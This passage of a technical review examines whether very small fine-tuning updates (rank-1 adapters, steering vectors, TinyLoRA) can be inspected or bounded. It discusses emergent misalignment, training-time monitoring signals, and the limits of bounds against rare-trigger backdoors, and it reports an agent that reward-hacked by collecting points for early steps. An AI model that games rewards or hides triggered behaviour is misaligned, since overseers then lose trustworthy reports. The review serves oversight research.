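A model's own direction does not account for all of its misaligned behaviour either. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating its own direction in the most effective layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it in more layers reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model did not remove the behaviour.

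Acting on a direction during training is riskier still. As the first section described, Nadaf blocked a few persona directions throughout fine-tuning and got no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt instead pushed a 7-billion-weight model's activity away from the persona direction while it learned bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, with an increase in all three repeats of the training. Random pushes of the same size did not raise it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training had compensated for the push by strengthening the persona. The two results may differ because training can counteract a constant push but not a complete block.

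Transfer seems to work among datasets of the same kind, which is somewhat useful to a developer who retrains the same model on similar data. It does not support a general detector, and the models most worth checking are those whose training data looks different from anything that has caused trouble before.

### The rotation during training

Turner and colleagues also reported that, with a single rank-1 adapter, the write direction b turned sharply over a short stretch of training, and misalignment emerged at around the same time. If such a turn were a reliable sign of misalignment, a developer could monitor that one vector during training and stop the run when it turned.

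Rao and colleagues describe the measure. Let v(t) be the vector at training step t. The measure is the cosine between two differences, one pointing back to where the vector was five steps earlier and one pointing ahead to where it will be five steps later:

cos( v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t) )

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the vector reverses. A sudden turn therefore appears as a spike.

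But the spike also appears when nothing is wrong. According to Masiak and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Isayama and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rotation in training on benign data. Masiak and colleagues conclude that the rotation is not diagnostic. This is not very surprising. B starts at zero, so the first few batches largely decide which way it points, and it may have to turn once training settles on a better direction.

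Rao and colleagues looked for the spike in a model trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw one at about step 200 of the first stage and none like it in the later stages. The measure rose and fell throughout, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They report that the spike did not coincide with misalignment, but the misalignment scores they cite come from a separate run with rank-32 adapters. Their evidence is therefore weaker than the benign-data result, which by itself rules out using the rotation as an alarm.

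The direction the vector turns in may still carry information. Banks and Huang partly repaired a misaligned rank-1 model by training it on its own answers. Ten rounds cut the rate of misaligned answers by 23% and turned the write vector by 14 degrees. Random turns of the same size did not repair the model. An inspector would have to know in advance which direction was bad to use this, and the comparisons between datasets show how hard that is.

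### Whether one direction can have one meaning

Even a rank-1 adapter with a unique read direction may be hard to describe. Masiak and colleagues argue that when one direction has to carry everything a fine-tune taught, its readings must mix several meanings. In the reasoning adapter, 22% of directions were clear, which fits that view. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, also fits it. The paper starts from the fact that a network stores its features in overlapping directions, so fine-tuning that amplifies one feature also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity. On that account, a label that named only the intended feature would be accurate but would omit the harmful ones next to it.

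An accident in Rao and colleagues' experiments shows how easily an adapter can learn more than one thing. At first, training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign their misaligned model, and further training on risky advice could not make it misaligned again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, risky advice could make the realigned model misaligned again. The original training had apparently taught the adapter something about length as well as safety, which the label "safe financial advice" would have left out.

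"By construction" is too strong, though. The reasoning adapter could spread what it learned across 448 directions, and GPT-5 mini judged about a hundred of them clear. A fine-tune might also teach only one thing. If training on bad advice only strengthens a general tendency that the base model already has, one direction with one meaning would be enough. Soligo and colleagues give a reason why training might favour this. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but it did so when they added a penalty for changing its other behaviour. Without the penalty, general misalignment fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances.

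"General misalignment" may not be a complete description of what the models learned. Li and colleagues took 822 ordinary user prompts that could be answered harmfully and measured, in the base model, how far each one lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best result and averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, and both choices make the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. But base models that were told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. So fine-tuning had a more local effect than switching on an evil character, and an inspector could not use the label "evil persona" to predict which prompts would draw harmful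 answers.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these swings, and a misalignment direction extracted in the usual way predicted them in only some models. A direction fitted to the finished models' own scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but to obtain it an inspector would first have to run the fine-tuned model on hundreds of prompts and grade the answers.

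## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A steering vector adds the same vector to a model's activations at every token of every prompt, whereas a rank-1 adapter's contribution depends on the input. An inspector therefore only has to work out what effect the vector has. Researchers usually compute steering vectors by comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts, but they can also train them with reinforcement learning.

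Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, did this for mathematics. They froze every weight and added one trainable vector to the residual stream at the end of each layer:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + s_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ at any token, and s_ℓ starts at zero. For each problem x the model writes N answers. The reward r(x, y) is again 1 or 0, and an answer y earns 1 only if it has the correct result inside a marked box. Its advantage is its reward minus the average for that problem:

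a(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/N) Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ)

The policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward, is then

∇J = E[ a(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, and only the vectors can change. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing.

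### How close a constant comes to full training

In a model with 14.7 billion weights, the vectors contain 245,000 numbers in total. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Base | Steering vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
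| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors fell clearly short only in the last model, where they recovered about 70% of the gain. They did less well when Sinii and colleagues trained and tested on GSM8K, where three of four models ended 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning. Rank-4 adapters cut those gaps to between 1 and 2.5 points.

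Some of the base scores suggest that training mostly taught the model how to present its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from one constant vector per layer. It could probably already solve many of the problems but did not write its answers in a form the checker accepts.

The reward need not even come from known answers: *Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 such numbers by rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. (TinyLoRA, which a later section covers, trains far fewer.)

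### What the last vector learned

When all the vectors train together, each adapts to the others, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them does. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy on the same six benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, as in training, and "greedy" means it always picks the most probable token.

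| | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Last-layer vector | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Penultimate-layer vector | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector alone closed 51% of the gap between the base Qwen model and full fine-tuning. To find out how, the researchers used the logit lens. The read-out layer scores each token as u·h, where u is that token's row of weights and h is the hidden state, so adding the steering vector s to h raises the score by u·s. Ranking tokens by how closely their rows align with s shows which ones the vector promotes. This method is nearly exact in the last layer because only a normalisation step lies between the vector and the read-out.

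The top token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. On 1,000 problems, the vector raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mainly at the very start of the answer. The vector is present at every position, but its effect depends on how likely each token already was.

The researchers then removed the vector and ended each prompt with "To", so the base model had to continue from that word. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. An answer that opens with "To" probably continues with something like "To solve this, we first", and then a worked solution. Most of what the vector had learned was to start answers with a particular word, though on the benchmarks this looked like better reasoning. Training on a different dataset produced the same word.

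Greedy decoding alone raised the base model's score from 14.3% to 24.8%, and the prefix "To" raised it to about 35%. So about 70% of the apparent gain from full fine-tuning, measured with sampling, was available without training. That leaves only 8 to 11 points that might reflect better reasoning, and formatting may explain some of those too. These results don't prove that full fine-tuning works through the same habits.

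The Llama results are weaker. With sampling, the last-layer vector closed about a fifth of the gap, but with greedy decoding it gave no improvement. No token stood out in the logit lens, where the highest cosine was 0.12 and the top tokens were variants of "final" and "Step". The vector mainly made "Step" more likely as the first token. Adding "Step" to the prompt improved the base model, and with greedy decoding it improved it more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later token.

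### One layer further back

The penultimate-layer vector passes through one more layer before the read-out. To find which parts of that layer mattered, Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points. In Qwen, adding it after the whole layer worked about as well as the last-layer vector. Adding it after the attention block but before the feed-forward block kept more than half of the gain, so the feed-forward block produces much of the gain.

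They traced the rest to a single attention head, one of several units that make up the attention block. A head computes weights A that determine how much to copy from each token, and those weights add up to 1. If the vector s enters only what the head copies, then

Σⱼ Aⱼ(xⱼ + s)W = Σⱼ AⱼxⱼW + sW

whatever the weights are. The head passes on a fixed vector, and its pattern of attention makes no difference. This derivation ignores a normalisation step, but a vector that the researchers trained directly after the attention block scored 38.8%, slightly above the original.

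In the examples the researchers examined, this vector also promoted "To", line breaks, the marks that open a comment in Python, and "calculations" in place of "solution". These look like habits of laying out a solution. The researchers suggest that the process words may keep the model from finishing too early, but they did not test that.

In Llama, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. Several heads may contribute together, or attention may not be needed at all, since a vector trained after the attention block did just as well in Llama too.

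### Moving vectors between models

The same paper tested whether vectors trained in one model help related models. In the table, 0 is the receiving model's score without vectors, and 1 is its score with a full set of vectors trained in that model itself.

| Vectors trained in | Added to base | Added to instruct | Added to maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
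| Qwen2.5-1.5B maths | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths | 0.74 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1.00 | 0.74 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.28 | 1.00 | – |

The negative entry, −0.34, reflects a small loss. The maths model's vectors lowered the 7B instruct model's accuracy from 35.8% to 34.8%, and the entry divides that loss by the gain from the instruct model's own vectors, which was only 3.1 points.

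Sinii and colleagues take the many positive entries as a sign that the useful directions mostly survive further fine-tuning. But one of their checks suggests that the base Llama's vectors only helped the instruct model handle one prompt template (the fixed text around each problem). With that template, the vectors raised the instruct model's score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different template, they had no effect (11.7% with them, 11.8% without), while the instruct model's own vectors still raised its score to 26.1%.

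### Image and video models

To draw whatever text a user asks for, a model must learn something other than a preference for a particular opening word. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studies image and video generators that start from random noise and refine it in steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the noisy picture.

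They took models that others had trained with RL and fitted steering vectors to the frozen base models so that the steered models' velocities matched those of the RL-trained models. Although the fitting used no reward, the vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the reward gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. They also trained vectors directly by RL, starting from zero, in the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These vectors achieved 104.6% of the ordinary RL gain for legible text and 103.6% for a score that predicts human preferences. The vectors contained 289,000 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA adapter from ordinary RL. In a blind comparison, 25 raters showed no clear preference between the two methods' images.

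A constant can have different effects on different prompts because the frozen attention blocks respond to it differently. In this model, the parts of the image attend both to each other and to the words of the prompt. Suppose an image token gives the words a share m of its attention, and a constant δ shifts the keys, the vectors that attention compares with the token's query q. The new share m′ satisfies

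m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ/√d)

where d is the length of q. Starting from a share of 20%, an exponent of 1 raises it to 40% and an exponent of −1 lowers it to 8%. The query depends on the prompt, so the same δ can do either. (In the real network, normalisation makes the shift vary somewhat between words.) When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens read the words as the unsteered model represents them, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in legible text. The RL-trained model kept 26.4% of its own, so both seem to rely on the same route.

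The fitted vectors also reproduced side effects. Training for human preferences had reduced the variation in colour to 55.0% of the base model's, and the vectors reduced it to 54.2%. Variety among images for the same prompt fell to 51.7% with training and 52.2% with the vectors. But the vectors closed only 88% of the gap in velocities for the preference-trained model and 69% for the text-trained one. Vectors fitted afterwards only approximate an unrestricted run, and they may miss behaviour that the reward does not measure. The frozen-base argument applies only to vectors that RL trained directly.

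Constant vectors also seem to suit RL better than other training. When supervised fine-tuning taught an image model to draw a fictional person, fitted vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, while an adapter of the same size recovered 81–91%. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast in language models. Vectors trained to imitate an RL-trained model recovered over 85% of its gain on most tasks, but did much worse at imitating models that had not been trained with RL.

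### Where the reading stops

The "To" result depends on the vector being right before the read-out. An earlier vector passes through frozen layers that can transform it. In their first paper, Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to vectors throughout a Llama model and had an OpenAI model group the resulting tokens. At layer 2 the tokens were programming terms and personal names, at layer 17 words such as "correctness", and at layer 30 connectives such as "because". They called the vectors highly interpretable but acknowledged that the lens ignores everything later layers do, which for layer 2 means nearly the whole network.

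In their second paper, the change from an early vector became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers as it moved up through Qwen. By the end of the model, the changes from all the earlier layers were similar to one another, with cosines of at least 0.75, but had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector's effect. The best single vector, in a middle layer, scored 40.1%, and its mechanism remains unexplained. A vector at layer 24 scored 21.1%, while one at layer 25 scored 38.2%, and the researchers traced the difference to a normalisation step between them.

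There is not always a single direction to label. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors one after another, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model scored 67.5% on science questions with the first set and still scored 62.0% with the eighth. Perpendicular vectors did worse in Sinii and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment changed only one layer at a time, and Cai and colleagues' vectors imitated a model already trained with RL. Meral and colleagues also obtained nearly equal gains in legible text from two sets of vectors with a cosine of only 0.33. If such different vectors produce similar behaviour, part of the explanation must be how the frozen layers process them.

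An inspector who looks only at the directions in which the model's activity varies most might miss nearly all of a vector. In Cai and colleagues' vectors, only 1–2% of the energy lay in the tenth of directions that account for most of this variation. Because Sinii and colleagues' vectors act on every prompt, they could also affect tasks other than mathematics, the only subject on which they were tested.

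## How small an RL update can be and what its size guarantees

The steering vectors that matched full fine-tuning on mathematics had up to a few hundred thousand trained parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) got much of the same kind of gain by training only 13. Nobody can interpret those 13 numbers, but having so few allows a statistical guarantee about the model's average performance.

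### How TinyLoRA works

Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of each frozen weight matrix W. The SVD breaks a matrix into pairs of directions, one that the matrix reads from its input and one that it writes to its output, and gives each pair a strength. Keeping only the r strongest pairs gives an approximation:

W ≈ UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the read directions, the columns of U are the write directions, and Σ holds the strengths. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small r × r table R in the middle of this product and freezes everything else:

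W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

The update takes readings along the r strongest read directions, mixes them according to R, and writes the results along the r strongest write directions. Morris and colleagues used r = 2, so R has four entries. TinyLoRA does not train even these four. It builds R from fixed random tables and trains only the amount of each:

R = z₁P₁ + z₂P₂ + … + z_uP_u

Suppose there is one random table, P₁ = [1 −2; 3 1], and training sets z₁ to 0.1. Then R = [0.1 −0.2; 0.3 0.1], so one trained number determines all four entries.

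The last step is to have several matrices share the same number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so one number per matrix makes 196. Sharing can reduce that total to one number for the whole model. With 13 numbers, each controls at least 15 matrices on average.

Morris and colleagues trained this model with RL on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, trying seven learning rates at each update size and averaging over three random starts. Training a single number raised accuracy by about 4 points from 76%. Training 13 numbers raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

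They also trained on harder problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Base | Smallest update | A few hundred numbers | About 100,000 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 46.1 (504) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 54.4 (392) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
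| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

In the 7B instruct model, an RL update of 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and an update of 392 recovered nearly all of it. The model trained specifically for mathematics needed a larger update.

The base and full fine-tuning scores in this table come from an earlier paper with a different set-up, so the comparison is only approximate. There, the 7B instruct model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without further training, 12 points more than the 76% that Morris and colleagues started from. Different test conditions alone can therefore take the model most of the way from 76% to the headline result of 91%. Much of what the model learned through the 13 numbers may have been how to present an answer, as with the steering vector that promoted the word "To".

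Morris and colleagues cite evidence from Wu and colleagues that Qwen models may also have been trained on similar problems. In their own tests, all in mathematics, Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained numbers and barely improved with fewer than five.

### Why RL may need so little room

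Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between RL and supervised training to the information each supplies. A supervised example contains a whole written solution, and training pushes the model to reproduce every token, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. In RL, the only new information is whether each of the model's own answers passed, which is at most one bit per answer. Accidental features of the answers also tend to cancel out, because the model keeps writing new answers and only the features that correlate with success keep earning reward.

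This explains why RL needs less room, but not why 13 numbers are enough. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers each could supply up to 90,000 bits, but 13 numbers of 16 bits each hold only 208. Most of the rewards must have either repeated information from other rewards or carried information that the adapter couldn't store. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

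Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits supervised training and RL each store about their training examples. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition with each method, and both reached about 94% accuracy. They compared how well the model predicted its training answers with how well it predicted comparable unseen answers. After correction for chance differences between the two sets, supervised training had stored roughly 193 bits about its 2,000 examples, and RL had stored roughly 57.

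In a second test, the training data contained secret codes. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while RL stored none. Even for a code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed it in at most ten of 1,536 answers during RL, so it almost never received a reward.

This suggests that RL rarely teaches facts the model would not produce by itself, which is mildly reassuring for an inspector. The result offers no protection against bad behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, because RL can reward such behaviour repeatedly. The experiment also used only artificial tasks and a small model of 0.5 billion weights.

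### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

The TinyLoRA results are part of a longer debate over whether adapters can replace full fine-tuning. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less of what the base model could do. Thinking Machines argued in 2025 that LoRA falls behind mainly when the training data contains more information than the adapter can store, the batches are large, or the adapter covers only the attention matrices. In its RL experiments on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning but needed a learning rate about ten times as high.

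LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach equal scores while changing the model differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting weight matrices and found that their SVDs had very different structures. So even an inspector with a complete description of an adapter would not know what full fine-tuning on the same data would have done.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that very small adapters gave little or no improvement in RL. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek R1. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.5% before RL, 44.9% after full fine-tuning, 42.5% with rank-32 adapters and still 40.5% with rank-1 adapters. VeRA, which, like TinyLoRA, trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices, reached 40.7%.

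The learning rate may explain part of this. Yin and colleagues tried nothing above 0.00001 for LoRA and used that rate in their main comparison, which could have left the adapters undertrained if Thinking Machines is right. The starting model may also matter, because it already wrote long, well-formatted solutions, so the easy gains from training a handful of parameters were probably gone. The differences between methods are also small enough for noise to matter, since rank 16 scored 43.9%, better than rank 32.

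Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that large adapters can fail when small ones don't. They trained Qwen3-8B on a set of very hard mathematics problems without a supervised stage first. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combined effect of batch size, learning-rate schedule and training length.

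On Llama 3.1 8B, none of the adapter types tested reached 4%. Full fine-tuning was run only on Qwen, so it is unclear whether the adapters or the base model caused the low results.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low-rank adapters can keep up with full RL because full RL mostly changes a matrix away from the strongest directions of its SVD, and low-rank adapters can approximate such changes, at least in short runs. Yin and colleagues' results give this some support, because an adapter that started from the strongest directions collapsed to 0.2% accuracy. But TinyLoRA works even though it acts only through the strongest directions, so the explanation is incomplete unless TinyLoRA has too few trained parameters to cause a similar collapse.

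Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are quick to check and the base models are already strong. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some support from DNA tasks, where it found that supervised training benefited from higher ranks while a lower rank was enough for RL. There is least evidence for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

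*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes RL with rank-32 adapters on 363 such tasks. The base model rarely solved any of them in four attempts, so RL had almost nothing to reward, and the researchers had to train the model on examples first. This limits any method that relies on abilities the base model already has. A small adapter also evidently has enough capacity for reward hacking. When an early version of the reward scored partial runs, the model learned to collect points for the early steps instead of finishing the task, and the researchers had to abandon that version.

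Adapters do worse when agents learn by imitation. *TimeWarp* (2026) reports that LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning for web-browsing agents at every rank tried, with the LoRA agents tending to stop early with wrong results. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found a similar weakness in conversations that follow a multi-step procedure. A rank-32 adapter behaved worse than full fine-tuning even though it predicted unseen conversations better on average, so a developer comparing only average prediction error would have chosen the worse model. As training continued, the adapter got worse at predicting later turns, which depend on keeping track of what has already happened.

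### Whether a small update is readable

None of the thirteen numbers stands for anything a person could recognise, even though they all fit on one line. Each sets how much of a random mixture is added to 15 or more matrices at once. The same training with a different random draw would probably produce quite different numbers, so a value such as 0.4 has no meaning apart from the draw. Labelling the matrices' read and write directions would not help much either, because those directions come from the frozen base model and the labels would describe what the matrices did before training.

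Although the last-layer steering vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B had thousands of parameters, it was far easier to interpret because it acted right before the read-out layer. How easily an update can be interpreted depends more on what it feeds into than on how many parameters it has.

An inspector could vary each of the 13 numbers in turn and see how the model's answers change. This would take much less compute than doing the same with millions of weights, but it would still only test behaviour on chosen prompts.

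### What small size can guarantee

A small update does limit how far a good training score can be due to luck. Suppose a developer fixes, before training, a rule that turns any string of 208 bits into an update. There are then 2²⁰⁸ possible updates, and training picks one that does well on the training prompts. For any one update chosen in advance, the chance that its average score on m random prompts exceeds its true average by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²), if scores run from 0 to 1. The chance that this happens to at least one of N updates is at most N times as large. Setting that to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

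t = √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

The gap grows with the logarithm of the number of possible updates, which is proportional to the number of bits in the update, and shrinks as the number of prompts increases.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this argument to language models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible update h satisfies

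R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here R(h) is the model's true average reward on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and R̂(h) is its measured average on the m training prompts, with n sampled answers to each. Δ is the range of the reward, which is 1 if answers are graded only as right or wrong. C is the number of bits needed to write down the update. The term 2 ln C accounts for allowing updates of different lengths, and 1/√n accounts for the randomness of the sampled answers.

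For 13 numbers of 16 bits, C = 208. With 7,500 prompts, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and very many answers per prompt, the gap is

√[(144.2 + 10.7 + 3.7) / 15,000] ≈ 0.10

So if the model answers 91% of its training problems correctly, its true accuracy on problems of that kind is at least about 81%. The table gives the formula's results for larger updates under the same conditions.

| Trained 16-bit numbers | Bits | Guaranteed gap at most |
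|---|---|---|
| 13 | 208 | 0.10 |
| 196 | 3,136 | 0.38 |
| 1,350 | 21,600 | 1.00 |
| 3 million (rank-1 adapters in Llama-3.1-8B) | 48 million | 47 |

Accuracy cannot fall by more than 1, so a bound that allows a drop of 1 or more guarantees nothing. This argument therefore cannot show whether the rank-1 adapters generalise well.

The guarantee holds only if the developer fixed everything else in advance. TinyLoRA's random tables add no bits to C because they are generated from a seed chosen before training. A developer who tried a million seeds and kept the best would have to add 20 bits to C, because the choice of seed would then carry information. An outside checker would need a record of such choices. The base model must also be independent of the training prompts. If Qwen had already been trained on the GSM8K problems, its training score would be inflated, and the formula would not account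 for that.

### Bounds for four real tasks

The 13-number example is only an illustration. Zhu and colleagues obtained their own bounds with somewhat larger updates to Qwen3.5-4B, for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The theorem puts no limit on how a developer finds the update, so they did the searching with a large adapter and charged only for the final small one:

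1. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter by RL, to serve as a teacher.
2. They trained a TinyLoRA student with 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the model, or 3,984 in total. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities supplied a training signal for every token.
3. They rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

The compressed updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, including 4 bits to account for choosing among ten ways of rounding. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Training TinyLoRA directly by RL, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15% on average.

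Large datasets made this possible. The mathematics update took 7,726 bits, and with 456,285 training problems, the penalty for its size is about 0.09. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds another 0.02. With GSM8K's 7,500 problems, the size penalty for the same update would be about 0.67.

Part of the guaranteed improvement may again come from better formatting. For database queries, the training reward was 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one, so a model can gain a good deal by learning to write queries in the required form. The base model averaged 0.04 and the student 0.64, and the guaranteed value was 0.56.

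### When a fresh test does better

An overseer who has new test prompts gains little from the update being small. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 2 applies to prompts that played no part in choosing the update, and its bound has no size term. With 7,500 fresh prompts and many answers to each, the guaranteed gap is about 0.016, however many weights the training run changed. About 175 fresh prompts would give the same 0.10 guarantee that the 13-number update gets from 7,500 training prompts. The bound based on size is mainly useful when test data is scarce, or when a developer may have reused the test set so often that it no longer counts as fresh.

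Fresh prompts can also come from a different subject. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the three tasks it had not trained for, and in nine of the twelve combinations the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. In the worst case, a student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the base model's. An overseer has to choose which other subjects to test, and each bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

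Both theorems are about average reward, so neither rules out a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000 and the model fails every time it appears, the average falls by only 0.00001. If the trigger never appears in the prompts the bound covers, it does not affect the average. A model may also earn full reward on a triggered prompt while doing something harmful that the reward does not measure.

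## Sparse training: changing few weights, or having few

The 13 trained numbers in the smallest TinyLoRA update each altered many weight matrices. An update can also be small because it leaves nearly every weight unchanged, and an inspector could then list the weights that did change. Some researchers enforce this during training, and others have found that ordinary RL seems to do it without such a constraint. A separate line of work trains whole models in which most weights are zero. These approaches are all called sparse training, but so far researchers have been able to describe a sizeable share of the weights only in the models with mostly zero weights.

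### Learning by deleting weights

Early methods for language models, from around 2021, gave new values to only some of the weights. Diff pruning learns a correction to each weight and penalises the number of nonzero corrections. BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by its weights.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, allow only one kind of change, which is to set an existing weight to zero. Their method, Deletion Tuning, works on one matrix in each feed-forward block, the gate projection. The block computes

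down( SiLU(gate(x)) ⊙ up(x) )

where gate, up and down are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero for strongly negative numbers, so the gate controls how much of each entry of up(x) gets through. Each gate weight W has a trainable score G, and during training the model replaces W with

W · σ(αG)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from negative to positive. Training raises α tenfold, which steepens the rise until nearly every factor is 0 or 1. In the finished model, a weight with a positive score keeps its original value and a weight with a negative score becomes zero.

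The table shows accuracy in per cent after RL on mathematics, for the best checkpoint of each run. The Llama models were tested on GSM8K and the Qwen models on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Base | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
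| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.7 | 44.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.4 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.4 | 58.4 | 58.5 |

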